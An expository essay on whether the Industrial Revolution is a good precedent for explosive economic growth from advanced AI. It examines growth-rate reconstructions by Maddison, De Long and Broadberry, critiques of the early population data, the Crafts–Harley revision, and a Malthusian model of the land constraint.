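# The Industrial Revolution as a precedent for economic growth under advanced machine intelligence

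## The comparison and the argument drawn from it

In the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, machinery and coal took over much of the work done by muscle, wind and water. Incomes then kept rising from one generation to the next. Economists and AI researchers now use it as a benchmark for the prospects of advanced machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, cheaply enough to be worth using. In July 2026 more than 200 of them, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's short statement *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

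The signatures are weak evidence for any particular rate of growth, because people with quite different growth forecasts could sign and someone expecting a boom could refuse. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the count was nearing 2,000 two days after the release, and attributed the broad agreement to wording the organisers had kept "tight and vague". The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* points out that the text is also conditional throughout. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who mocked the statement in public, granted that AI might have big effects but objected to asking policymakers to act before they know what they are doing.

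"Larger" is vague too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and did not sign, has spoken of "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", but it is also unclear what would be ten times as large. It could be yearly growth, the total gain in income or the number of jobs displaced. These are separate quantities, and the first two are less closely linked than one might think.

### What happened, and when

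Historians usually date the first phase of the Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to the 1830s or 1840s. Cheaper iron, better steam engines and machines for spinning cotton came early, and railways came later. Over the nineteenth century, industry spread to western Europe and North America. The inventions came well before their effect on the economy. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small fraction of the economy.

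The break in the growth figures matters most for arguments about AI. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Gregory Clark writes that growth in measured efficiency in England rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within fifty years of 1800. He adds that the event has defied simple economic explanation, which makes it harder to use as a model for something else.

### Growth rates, doubling times and what they measure

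A growth rate is the yearly percentage increase of a quantity. The doubling time is the number of years the quantity needs to double, and for a yearly rate $g$ it equals

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

Four rates cover most of the ground in this debate:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 693 years | 1.01 | 1.1 |
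| 1% | about 70 years | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.34 | 19 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 13.8 | about 250 billion |

For low growth rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years. At 30% this gives 2.3 years, which is slightly too short. The figure in the bottom right-hand cell is absurd, so any sensible claim about 30% growth must concern a limited period. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, the historian Ian Morris observes that even another century at the past average of 3.5% would make the world economy about thirty times bigger, and that this could not happen just by scaling up the present economy.

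Economic growth can mean growth in total output or in output per head. Total output is everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Economists call the figure for the whole world gross world product. Output per head is total output divided by population. If output and population both grow 1% a year, the economy expands but people are no richer on average, and something close to this seems to have happened for much of history. Total output grows at roughly the rate of population growth plus the rate of growth in output per head. Unlike additional human workers, machine workers would add to output without adding to the population.

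Total factor productivity is the output obtained from given amounts of labour, capital and land. Leaving land out, a standard way to write production is

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha},$$

where $Y$ is output, $L$ labour, $K$ capital (machines, buildings and so on), $\alpha$ the weight of labour and $A$ total factor productivity. If labour and capital each grow 1% a year and output grows 2%, then $A$ must have grown by about 1%. Economists infer it as a remainder and never observe it directly. Clark's "efficiency" is a quantity of this kind.

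Given these distinctions, the July statement could, on one fair reading, come true at a growth rate that most people in this debate would call moderate. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts the growth of British output per head at about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and about 1.02% between 1850 and 1913. This roughly fifteenfold rise cut the doubling time from roughly 990 years to 68, so output per head did not quite double in the 63 years to 1913. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend thinking about levels first, and calculate that a society needs growth of only 4.7% a year to become twice as rich in fifteen years. Such a society would exceed Britain's gain from 1850 to 1913 in about a quarter of the time.

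The last distinction concerns the shape of growth over time. Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes as long as the one before. It is faster than exponential when the rate itself rises. The version that matters most here is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises with the size already reached:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{c}, \qquad c > 1.$$

With $c = 1$ this is ordinary exponential growth. With $c = 2$ each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25 and 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, so the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. Nobody expects infinite output, so the equation must stop applying before then, and the question is how far up the curve it remains a guide. David Roodman fitted a model of this family to the long-run data in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*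 (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He was struck mainly by how unstable such systems are, and thought they could end in implosion as well as explosion.

### Explosive growth

Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report also for Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate of about 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same figure but require world output to exceed its previous maximum by 30%, so that a rebound from a catastrophe does not count.

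"Explosive" describes how fast output grows, whether or not the growth rate keeps rising, so steady exponential growth of 30% a year would qualify. That is a very high threshold. Fifteen years at 30% would multiply output about fifty-fold. China never sustained more than about 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, even though it could adopt existing technology. Even the 10–15% a year that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested is well below 30%.

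Clancy's fifteenfold rise is in the growth of output per head in one country, while Davidson's tenfold rise is in the growth of total world output. People in this debate treat the two as interchangeable, partly because both come to "about ten times". Clancy's multiple is also sensitive to small errors in the medieval growth rate, because that rate is close to zero. If it had been 0.14% instead of 0.07%, the multiple would have been about seven.

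### The argument in four premises

The argument from the Industrial Revolution to AI comes in many versions. Most of them have this skeleton:

1. Growth rose many-fold around industrialisation.
2. The cause was of a kind that can recur.
3. Advanced machine intelligence would supply that cause.
4. Nothing else would hold growth down for long.

If all four are true, growth should rise many-fold again once such machines are in wide use.

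The second premise does not specify the cause, and authors propose different ones. Davidson describes a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer societies stopped having more children. Machines that could stand in for workers and researchers would restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra machines. *Explosive growth from substitution* gives a different cause. Producers found ways to do without land, which until then had limited production, and AI might let them do without labour in a similar way.

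Premises 2 and 3 therefore largely depend on each other. If the feedback loop between people and ideas drove the acceleration, machines would have to do research as well as ordinary production to cause another. If escaping a scarce input was enough to cause it, replacing workers with machines might be enough to repeat it, even without faster scientific progress. If the cause was good institutions, a possibility Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight, it is much less clear that a larger workforce of any kind would reproduce the effect.

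The argument also requires machines that can do more than those in the definition. Davidson illustrates his case with robots that can do any task a human labourer can do, for less money. Advanced machine intelligence, as defined above, covers cognitive work. Someone can therefore accept that AI will soon do most desk work without accepting premise 3 in the form that the growth models need.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

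People draw two conclusions from this comparison. The weaker one is that nobody can rule out a large acceleration merely because it would be new. In the figures Davidson uses, world output grew about 0.3% a year around 1400 and about 3% around 1900, and each rate was higher than any seen before. Someone who expected growth to stay within its past range would have been wrong both times. Adam Smith, Malthus and Ricardo wrongly dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth because the supply of land was fixed, which was an excellent reason at the time, according to a column reposted as Business Insider's *An Amazing Chart On Energy Use During The Industrial Revolution*.

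The weak conclusion requires only premise 1 and an admission that nobody fully understands what drives growth over centuries. Davidson calls this attitude the "ignorance story" and thinks 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries is too short a record to exclude another rise in the growth rate. He is probably right, but the conclusion removes one objection to explosive growth without establishing how likely such growth is. The same uncertainty leaves room for stagnation, which Davidson also finds highly plausible.

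The strong conclusion is that the size or date of the next acceleration can be predicted from history. The argument about dates is roughly that world growth took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and a few hundred to climb from 0.3% to 3%, so the step to 30% should take a few decades. A hyperbolic curve fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047. Roodman's model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

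That curve does not take AI into account. The date it gives would be meaningful only if the mechanism that bent the curve upwards were still operating. Davidson, who sets out these extrapolations, thinks it stopped when birth rates fell, so he does not trust them unless machines arrive that can replace human workers. He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that number. These judgements concern a conditional claim, that growth would follow if such machines arrived, and the historical record is one of several supports for it.

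### Which premise each camp disputes

Almost no one disputes premise 1 as a statement about Britain. The disagreement is over whether the rise in growth is part of a longer pattern and what can be inferred from it. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested the idea that growth has risen with the size of the economy over the very long run, and found less reason to expect a future explosion in growth. Clancy accepts the fifteenfold figure but disputes the inference. He argues that years with growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common when industrialisation began and are much rarer now, so a tenfold acceleration today would be a far bigger departure from experience. If he is right, this undermines even the weak conclusion, because an economist today would have more reason for disbelief than an observer in 1750 did.

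On premise 2, the camps disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, part of a continuous acceleration, or a jump from one "growth mode" to another, Robin Hanson's term for a long period with a roughly constant doubling time. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) notes that even the one-off reading is relevant to AI, since it would suggest that particular new technologies can sometimes shift the whole world economy. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky guesses that even if the smooth curve of accelerating growth failed, a good replacement would still leave a fair chance of explosive growth this century. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu calls acceleration on roughly this scale "something of a historical norm", counting the adoption of farming as an earlier case.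 His opponent doubts that models built for one setting work so far outside it.

Doubts about premise 3 concern what the machines will be able to do, and when. Kishtainy points out that much of the economy consists of physical tasks such as poaching eggs, cutting hair and calming crying toddlers. *Explosive growth from substitution* supports the argument overall but concedes that present data provide little evidence of how close AI is to replacing labour at the necessary speed.

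Most economists who expect modest effects make their stand on premise 4. Moll and Imas are a good example because they grant so much. They think AI capabilities are already exploding, and they show that a textbook model with innocent-looking numbers yields explosive growth. Then they list what must hold at once for double-digit growth to happen in practice:

- automation has to be fast and spread across the whole economy;
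- people have to keep spending heavily on the things machines make;
- firms need buyers for the output and a reason to invest;
- AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value;
- automated research has to speed up technology enormously.

Their claim covers the next ten to fifteen years and does not extend to 2080 or 2100, so they and Davidson could both be right.

Others on this side rely on the parts of the economy that AI would barely affect. An Oxford author estimates in *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) that manufacturing, law, banking and similar professions make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year, after which the added growth ends. The calculation depends entirely on the 20% share, and therefore on rejecting premise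 3 for the rest of the economy. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* relies more on delay, citing the roughly fifty years, from the 1890s to the 1940s, that electricity took to displace steam.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, most of them to premise 4, and take regulation and scarce physical inputs seriously. They fault the rest mainly because critics seldom quantify them. A bottleneck might cap growth at 4% a year or at 25%, so showing that one exists doesn't establish how much it would limit growth.

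## Output, population and invention before and after industrialisation

Nobody collected statistics on total output in 1500 or 1750, so the evidence for premise 1, that growth rose many-fold around industrialisation, consists of reconstructions. The standard source is the Maddison Project Database, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison at the University of Groningen. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) describes its latest release. According to Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024), some of the database's country estimates go back to the year 1, but its regional estimates start only in 1820, so it lacks regional figures for the earlier years that the argument needs.

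For world output before then, people in this debate rely heavily on one short paper, De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). It multiplies the economist Michael Kremer's population estimates by De Long's own estimates of output per head to produce a series from one million BC to 2000. Britain has much better records. For British output, the database uses Stephen Broadberry and colleagues' *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), which rebuilds national output from evidence on farming, industry and services.

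### Growth rates since the year 1000

Each cell gives growth per year, with the doubling time in years in brackets.

| Place and period | Total output | Output per head | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1000–1500 | 0.10% (680) | 0.01% (9,700) | 0.09% (730) |
| World, 1500–1750 | 0.31% (220) | 0.10% (670) | 0.21% (330) |
| World, 1750–1850 | 0.69% (100) | 0.17% (400) | 0.51% (140) |
| World, 1850–1900 | 1.6% (45) | 0.95% (73) | 0.61% (110) |
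| World, 1900–1950 | 1.9% (36) | 1.1% (66) | 0.88% (79) |
| World, 1950–2000 | 4.0% (18) | 2.1% (33) | 1.8% (38) |
| Britain, 1252–1652 | 0.1% (about 550) | 0.07% (990) | under 0.1% (over 1,000) |
| Britain, 1652–1750 | 0.5% (140) | 0.4% (170) | 0.1% (700) |
| Britain, 1750–1850 | 1.6% (44) | 0.6% (120) | 1.0% (70) |
| Britain, 1850–1913 | 2.1% (33) | 1.0% (68) | 1.1% (63) |
| Britain, 1913–1950 | 1.3% (54) | 0.9% (77) | 0.4% (170) |
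| Britain, 1950–2022 | 2.2% (32) | 1.8% (39) | 0.4% (170) |

The world rows are calculated from De Long's levels. He gives no estimate for 1913, so the break falls at 1900. His figure for 2000 is a projection made in 1998. The British rows join Broadberry and colleagues' series to modern national accounts and cover only England before 1700. They are accurate to one decimal place at best. The row for 1913–1950 is less reliable than its date suggests, because the Maddison Project, in notes reproduced by Our World in Data, expresses doubts about British price changes between 1908 and 1950, a period with two wartime inflations.

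World output grew about fifteen times faster in 1850–1900 than in 1000–1500, and about forty times faster in 1950–2000. Premise 1 easily holds on that measure. For output per head, comparing 1850–1900 with 1000–1500 gives a multiple of about 130, but that number is meaningless because De Long's estimates for 1000 and 1500, 494 and 512 dollars (in 1990 prices), differ by far less than the likely error in either. Percentage points are a safer measure. Growth in output per head rose from roughly zero to about one percent a year by the late nineteenth century and about two percent after 1950.

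The growth rate of total output is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. Population growth accounted for more than nine tenths of growth in world output between 1000 and 1500, and still accounted for three quarters between 1750 and 1850, during early industrialisation. Its share fell to about two fifths in the half-century after 1850 and was a little under half after 1950. From the Middle Ages to the late twentieth century, population supplied about 45% of the increase in the growth rate of world output. Part of the tenfold or greater rise in world growth attributed to industrialisation was therefore a population boom. Another such boom is very unlikely, so a similar rise in growth would need machines to take the place of the extra people.

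Britain also complicates premise 1. Its output per head grew only about 0.6% a year during the classic Industrial Revolution, between 1750 and 1850, up by about half from perhaps 0.4% in the previous century. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson date the start of English productivity growth earlier still, to about 1600. Clancy's fifteenfold rise is a fair comparison of two eras, 1850–1913 and a period that ended in 1652, but it is a poor measure of how growth changed as machines were introduced because it skips the two centuries in which most of the change took place.

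Britain was also unusual. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), a summary from the Groningen centre that runs the database, reports new income estimates for 13 countries from before industrialisation. They show pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only after then.

### The rise and fall of population growth

In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, Newberry (2023) surveyed the long-run population series and chose the HYDE database as the least bad. He found no sustained population growth among hunter-gatherers, then typical growth of 0.1% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1750 and 1% a year since. The highest annual rate on record is 2.2%.

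World population growth peaked in the 1960s. In De Long's table it was fastest in 1965–1970, at 2.1% a year, a rate that doubles the population in 34 years. Growth had slowed to roughly 1.2% by the start of the 2000s and to 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), which uses UN figures. The world's population may never double again. The UN Population Division's latest projections, from 2024, show it rising from 8.2 billion that year to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slipping to 10.2 billion by 2100, as Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports.

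World output now grows about 3% a year, down from 4% in 1950–2000. Population growth fell from 1.8% to 0.8% over the same period, which on these rough figures accounts for the whole slowdown. Output per head is still growing at about 2% a year, so the slower growth of total output is not in itself evidence that technological progress has slowed.

### Successive doublings of world output

The AI researcher Paul Christiano used De Long's series in a post called *Hyperbolic growth*, which lists how long world output took to double each time, starting from the year 1:

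| Doubling ends in about | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling had already taken more than 20 years when he wrote. On these figures, the Industrial Revolution looks like one stretch of a long acceleration. The biggest proportional drop in doubling time, from 600 years to 200, came before the steam engine mattered and in the centuries for which De Long's figures are weakest.

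A reader of the post emphasised the slowdown at the end of the list. He argued that world output had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from around 6% to around 3.5%, whereas in earlier history three doublings had always brought faster growth. Christiano thought that extrapolating from forty years of slowing growth was no safer than extrapolating from the longer acceleration. Because population growth slowed after 1970, neither trend is very informative without an account of where the extra workers will come from.

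Christiano's choice of column also affects the list. De Long gives two main versions of output, and Christiano used the one De Long does not prefer. Standard estimates value past production at recent prices without accounting for whether a good existed at the time. De Long points out that, by this method, he would lose nothing if he kept his income but could not buy anything invented since 1800. He estimates that about three quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, which implies that the range of goods has grown fourfold. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of kinds of goods. De Long's preferred series therefore multiplies the gain in output per head since 1800 by four, an adjustment he calls "somewhat arbitrary".

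Output per head rose about eightfold between 1800 and 2000 without the adjustment and more than thirtyfold with it. Interpolating in the preferred column gives about 65 years for the doubling that began in the early 1770s, compared with 100 in Christiano's list, and about 18 years for the one that ended in the late 1990s. The slowdown after 1975 remains but is milder. Christiano chose the unadjusted column because he trusted it more for comparisons with the distant past, which is reasonable, but his list therefore leaves out much of what was new about industrial growth.

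### The pace of invention and science

Inventions affect output figures only once they are widely used, so measures of invention itself might give a better date for the acceleration. Several such measures exist, and the differences between them are informative.

The price of light is the most dramatic example. The economist William Nordhaus tested a Roman terracotta lamp, and Asterisk's *We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* recounts his findings. For a fixed amount of energy, the lamp gave 17.5 units of light and a tallow candle of 1800 gave 22, an improvement of about a quarter in some eighteen centuries. A fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave about 20,000. The yearly rate of improvement rose from roughly 0.01% to about 3.6%. The working time needed to pay for a given amount of light fell by a factor of 45,000 between 1800 and 1992. To buy a thousand lumen-hours, about what an 18-watt bulb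 gives in an hour, an average worker had to work 5.4 hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992.

Light is close to the most favourable example, though, and other goods, such as haircuts, have improved far less. Nordhaus therefore considered how much of total spending goes on goods that improved as light did. By conventional measures, real wages rose about 13-fold between 1800 and 1992, or 1.3% a year. If relatively few goods improved as light did, the rise was about 40-fold, or 1.9% a year, and if many did, it was about 190-fold, or 2.8% a year. Conventional statistics may therefore understate annual growth since 1800 by a third to a half, which would make the break at industrialisation sharper than the table above suggests.

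Energy use rose much more smoothly. According to the historian E. A. Wrigley's figures, in the column that Business Insider reposted, England and Wales consumed about 65,000 terajoules a year in the 1560s and 1.84 million in the 1850s. Dividing by England's population gives about 21 and 110 gigajoules per head, both a little too high because that population excludes Wales. This fivefold rise over 290 years averages under 0.6% a year. Coal use per head roughly doubled every half-century throughout, with no obvious break in 1760 or 1800.

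Growth in total energy use sped up from about 0.6% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to 1.6% in the second half and 2.6% in the first half of the nineteenth. Part of this acceleration came from population and part from a change in the mix of energy sources. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy in the 1560s, half by 1700 and more than nine tenths by the 1850s, so the total came to grow at coal's rate. A total can accelerate without any of its parts accelerating if the fastest-growing part starts small. Energy use is also a flawed measure of invention because it counts the fuel burned and ignores what people got from it, so a steam engine that does the same work with half the coal registers as a decline.

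Patenting accelerated more sharply. Counts based on Bennet Woodcroft's nineteenth-century index give about 90 English patents in the 1750s, hardly more than in the 1720s. The number rose to about 200 in the 1760s and about 4,600 in the 1840s, growing a little over 4% a year for ninety years. But many inventors went without patents or kept their methods secret, because before the reform of 1852 a patent cost more than £100, several years' pay for a labourer. Patent counts also give a new corkscrew the same weight as James Watt's separate condenser, and they would rise if inventors became keener on patenting, even if they were no more inventive.

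In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2015) measured the growth of science by counting the publications that later papers cite, by year of publication, back to 1650. They found growth of under 1% a year until about the middle of the eighteenth century, 2–3% until the period between the world wars, and 8–9% from then until about 2010. The count misses early work that modern scientists have stopped citing, which probably exaggerates the later growth. Using databases of publications instead, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) estimated overall growth since the seventeenth century at about 4% a year, a doubling every 17 years.

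Neither count measures progress. Publications grew faster in the twentieth century than in any earlier period, yet output per head in the richest countries grew at a fairly steady rate of about 2% a year. Many mechanics and ironmasters of the Industrial Revolution published nothing.

Patents and publications both began to grow faster around the middle of the eighteenth century, some eighty years before British output per head was growing at 1% a year. Such a lag is to be expected if inventions reach the economy slowly, as steam did. The date of the acceleration therefore depends on the measure used. It began around 1560 or earlier for coal, around 1760 for patents, and after 1820 for world income.

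### How economists make the early figures

Good estimates of world output per head begin in 1820, with Maddison. To go further back, De Long noticed that between then and the Second World War, world population grew faster when the world was richer. In that period each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more output per head:

$$y \approx y_0 + 1165\,n,$$

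where $y$ is output per head in 1990 dollars, $n$ is population growth in percent a year and $y_0$ is the income at which population stands still. He then assumed that the same relation held for all earlier history and worked out incomes from population growth. It is a Malthusian assumption, meaning that higher income lets more children survive, and it failed after 1945, when richer countries stopped having more of them.

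The method creates a problem for premise 1, because De Long's figures for output per head before 1820 are calculated from population growth, not from evidence about output. If population growth rises from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, the formula adds about 117 dollars to estimated income per person, whether or not anyone produced more. Hanson (2000) thought the approach clever and explained why De Long needed it. Before about 1500 incomes stayed close to subsistence, so population alone is a fair guide to output, and for the last century or so there are actual estimates of output. De Long used the formula to fill the gap from roughly 1500 to 1850, the period in which growth took off.

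De Long also reports an alternative estimate, based on the assumption that incomes were flat until 1500 and then grew at Maddison's assumed rates. Both assumptions are defensible, but this one doubles the estimated growth in output per head between 1500 and 1750, from 0.10% to 0.20% a year.

In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, he admitted that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from population. The reasoning is better than he makes it sound. People with plenty of land and food can double their numbers every generation, as European settlers in America did, growing at about 2.5% a year. World population grew only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so something, presumably scarcity, was holding growth down.

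Skeletons provide good independent evidence that most people in preindustrial farming societies were poor for a long time. Adult men in these societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 both today and before agriculture, and their teeth and bones show signs of malnutrition. But we can't tell from skeletons whether economic growth was 0.05% or 0.15% a year.

Maddison used a different method but also relied heavily on assumptions. According to De Long, he assumed that from 1500 to 1820 output per head was constant in Asia and Africa and grew 0.1% a year in Latin America and eastern Europe and 0.2% a year in western Europe, the last figure taken from Simon Kuznets. Maddison warns in his notes to *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) that the documentation before 1820 is weaker and that the estimates involve more conjecture. He assumed that French incomes stagnated in the later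 seventeenth century because two writers of the time described hunger and constant war.

Maddison could check some of his estimates against the growth of towns. Western Europe had almost no towns of more than 10,000 people in the year 1000, but by 1800 about a tenth of its population lived in them. Over the same period, the Chinese share rose only from 3% to 3.8%. A country that can feed more townspeople must be producing more food beyond what farmers eat. There is therefore some evidence for stagnation in Asia before 1820, but the flat incomes in Maddison's tables are often assumed.

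Estimates for earlier periods rest on less evidence. Asterisk traces the Maddison Project's estimates for the year 1 to a single paper on the Roman Empire. That paper relied on one wheat price for Roman Egypt between the mid-first and mid-second centuries, and on three sources for unskilled wages, spread over some 250 years. Gregory Clark, reviewing Maddison's work in 2009, compared his figures for the years before 1820 to the holy relics that medieval pedlars sold around Europe. He argued in particular that Maddison underestimated incomes in medieval England, since labourers in the 1440s earned several times what they needed to survive. Clark largely won that argument, and in 2015 estimates by Broadberry and colleagues replaced Maddison's for Britain. Estimates for much of the rest of the world have not been similarly replaced.

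The familiar chart of world output shows none of this. Our World in Data produces a single smooth line by starting with World Bank figures for 1990 onwards, extending them back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, and extending them further back with growth rates from Maddison's older database.

### Guinnane's criticism of the population series

De Long's early income estimates are derived from population and Maddison's early totals depend on it, so errors in the population figures carry over into both. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines the source behind most of these series, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones joked in their introduction that they "haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical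 atlases for a general audience.

Guinnane found that many of the population figures began as round percentage changes. In 35% of countries, the population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000, and in nearly two thirds it changes by a multiple of 50%. McEvedy and Jones admit that there is nothing to base a calculation on for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they give figures anyway. Often they seem to have decided what sort of economy a place had and how many people it could feed, so an economist who uses their population figures as a sign of prosperity is arguing in a circle.

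McEvedy and Jones defended their estimate of world population in the year 1 partly because it fitted the rising exponential curve that, they said, everyone agreed best described human population growth. When people fit curves to these data and find a smooth rise, the result partly reflects that assumption, which is particularly damaging for premise 1.

Agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are accurate, because, as Newberry shows, they copy one another. Kremer used McEvedy and Jones, De Long used Kremer, Maddison used McEvedy and Jones for most places before 1500, and the HYDE database is nearly identical to their atlas before the twentieth century. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from decades earlier. De Long also remarked that the agreement among the series does not make them correct.

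England is one country whose population before industrialisation can be estimated. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked back from the 1841 census to 1541, using estimates of births, deaths and migration.

| England and Wales | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% a year | 0.5% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

McEvedy and Jones estimate that population growth slowed through the century and a half before industrialisation, whereas Wrigley and Schofield estimate that it stopped and then picked up. If the atlas gets the direction of change wrong in one of the best-documented countries, its half-century figures for Burma or Peru deserve very little trust. Guinnane mainly criticises research that compares countries statistically. In a world total, errors for single countries could partly cancel, but only if they were independent,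 and McEvedy and Jones often gave the same growth rate to every place they thought similar.

### The Crafts–Harley revision

Even the estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution have changed a lot. In the 1960s the standard estimates, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, were that British output per head grew about 1.1% a year between 1780 and 1801 and 1.6% between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley reworked the evidence in the 1980s and restated their case in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992). They put the rates at roughly 0.35% and 0.5%. They also lowered the estimates of industrial output growth for the two periods from 3.4% and 4.4% a year to about 2% and 2.8%.

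Earlier indices overstated industrial growth mainly because they gave too much weight to cotton and a few similar trades. Suppose that cotton output grows 8% a year and the rest of industry 1%. Industry as a whole grows 2.4% if cotton is a fifth of it at the start, but only 1.35% if cotton is a twentieth. Cotton grew unusually fast and left good records, but most British workers in 1800 were still in trades that steam and machinery had barely changed.

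Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected at the time that such national accounts miss much of the change, including new products and the work of women and children. Their objection was reasonable, but later estimates have stayed much closer to Crafts and Harley's than to Deane and Cole's.

The revision does not change the estimates of fast growth in the later nineteenth century. It implies that Britain was richer in 1780 than people had thought, since slower growth has to lead up to the same income in 1831, and that growth sped up gradually. An economist with perfect statistics in 1800 would have seen output per head growing at well under 1% a year, despite the burst of invention then under way. AI could also have little effect on growth at first, and modest growth figures in the early years of a new technology are weak evidence against a large effect later.

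### What survives

How much an error matters depends on how long a period one averages over. If the starting level is wrong by a factor $k$ and the period lasts $n$ years, the yearly growth rate is wrong by about

$$\Delta g \approx \frac{\ln k}{n}.$$

A twofold error in the starting population changes the estimated annual growth rate by 1.4 percentage points over 50 years, but by only 0.14 points over 500. Half-century growth rates from the early series are therefore close to worthless, but averages over many centuries can be quite good even when the population figures are guesses.

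Population grew much more slowly before industrialisation than it has since 1950, and no plausible correction to the early estimates would change that. De Long estimates that the world had 265 million people in the year 1000. If the true number was between half and twice that, growth from then until 1750 averaged between 0.04% and 0.23% a year. Since 1950 it has averaged about 1.6%.

The evidence that sustained growth of nearly 1% a year in output per head was new hardly depends on the early estimates. World output per head was about 788 dollars in 1850, a figure based on Maddison's firmer nineteenth-century estimates, and it grew 0.95% a year over the next fifty years. If it had grown at that rate before 1850 too, it would have been below 400 dollars, a common estimate of bare subsistence, until the late 1770s. If subsistence is instead put at 330 dollars, roughly the lowest figure in De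 Long's series, output per head would have been below that level until the 1750s. Growth could not have continued at that rate for long before then, because earlier generations would have starved.

The exact multiples are unreliable because they divide by a number close to zero. The shape of the curve before about 1750 is also unreliable. The table shows world output growing three times as fast in 1500–1750 as in 1000–1500, but the whole difference comes from population guesses and a formula that turns them into incomes. The record does support Premise 1 as a claim that growth was very slow for a very long time and then became much faster. Using the speed of that acceleration to predict when the next one will happen, however, means relying on the part of the record that is mostly conjecture.

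## The land constraint and how it was lifted

According to Premise 2, whatever made growth accelerate can happen again. One possible cause is that production came to depend less on land, which is in fixed supply. England is the best place to test this idea because its wage and population records go back to the thirteenth century, and testing it there doesn't require guesses about world output.

### Wages in a Malthusian economy

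Suppose an economy produces output $Y$ from land $Z$ and workers $L$:

$$Y = A Z^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $A$ is productivity, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on land. One percent more land would raise output by about $\alpha$ percent. If land and workers both doubled, output would double. But the amount of land is fixed, and doubling the workers alone multiplies output by only $2^{1-\alpha}$, because each worker then has less land to work with. If employers hire until the last worker's output only just covers his pay, the wage is

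$$W = (1-\alpha) A \left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the population raises output by 41% and lowers the wage by 29%.

Malthus supplied the other half of the model. When incomes rise, people marry earlier and fewer die young, so the population grows and wages fall again. An invention that raises $A$ by 10% makes people richer for a while, but with $\alpha = 0.5$, the population eventually grows by 21% and wages return to their old level. Wages can stay above that level only if productivity keeps growing, so that the population never catches up.

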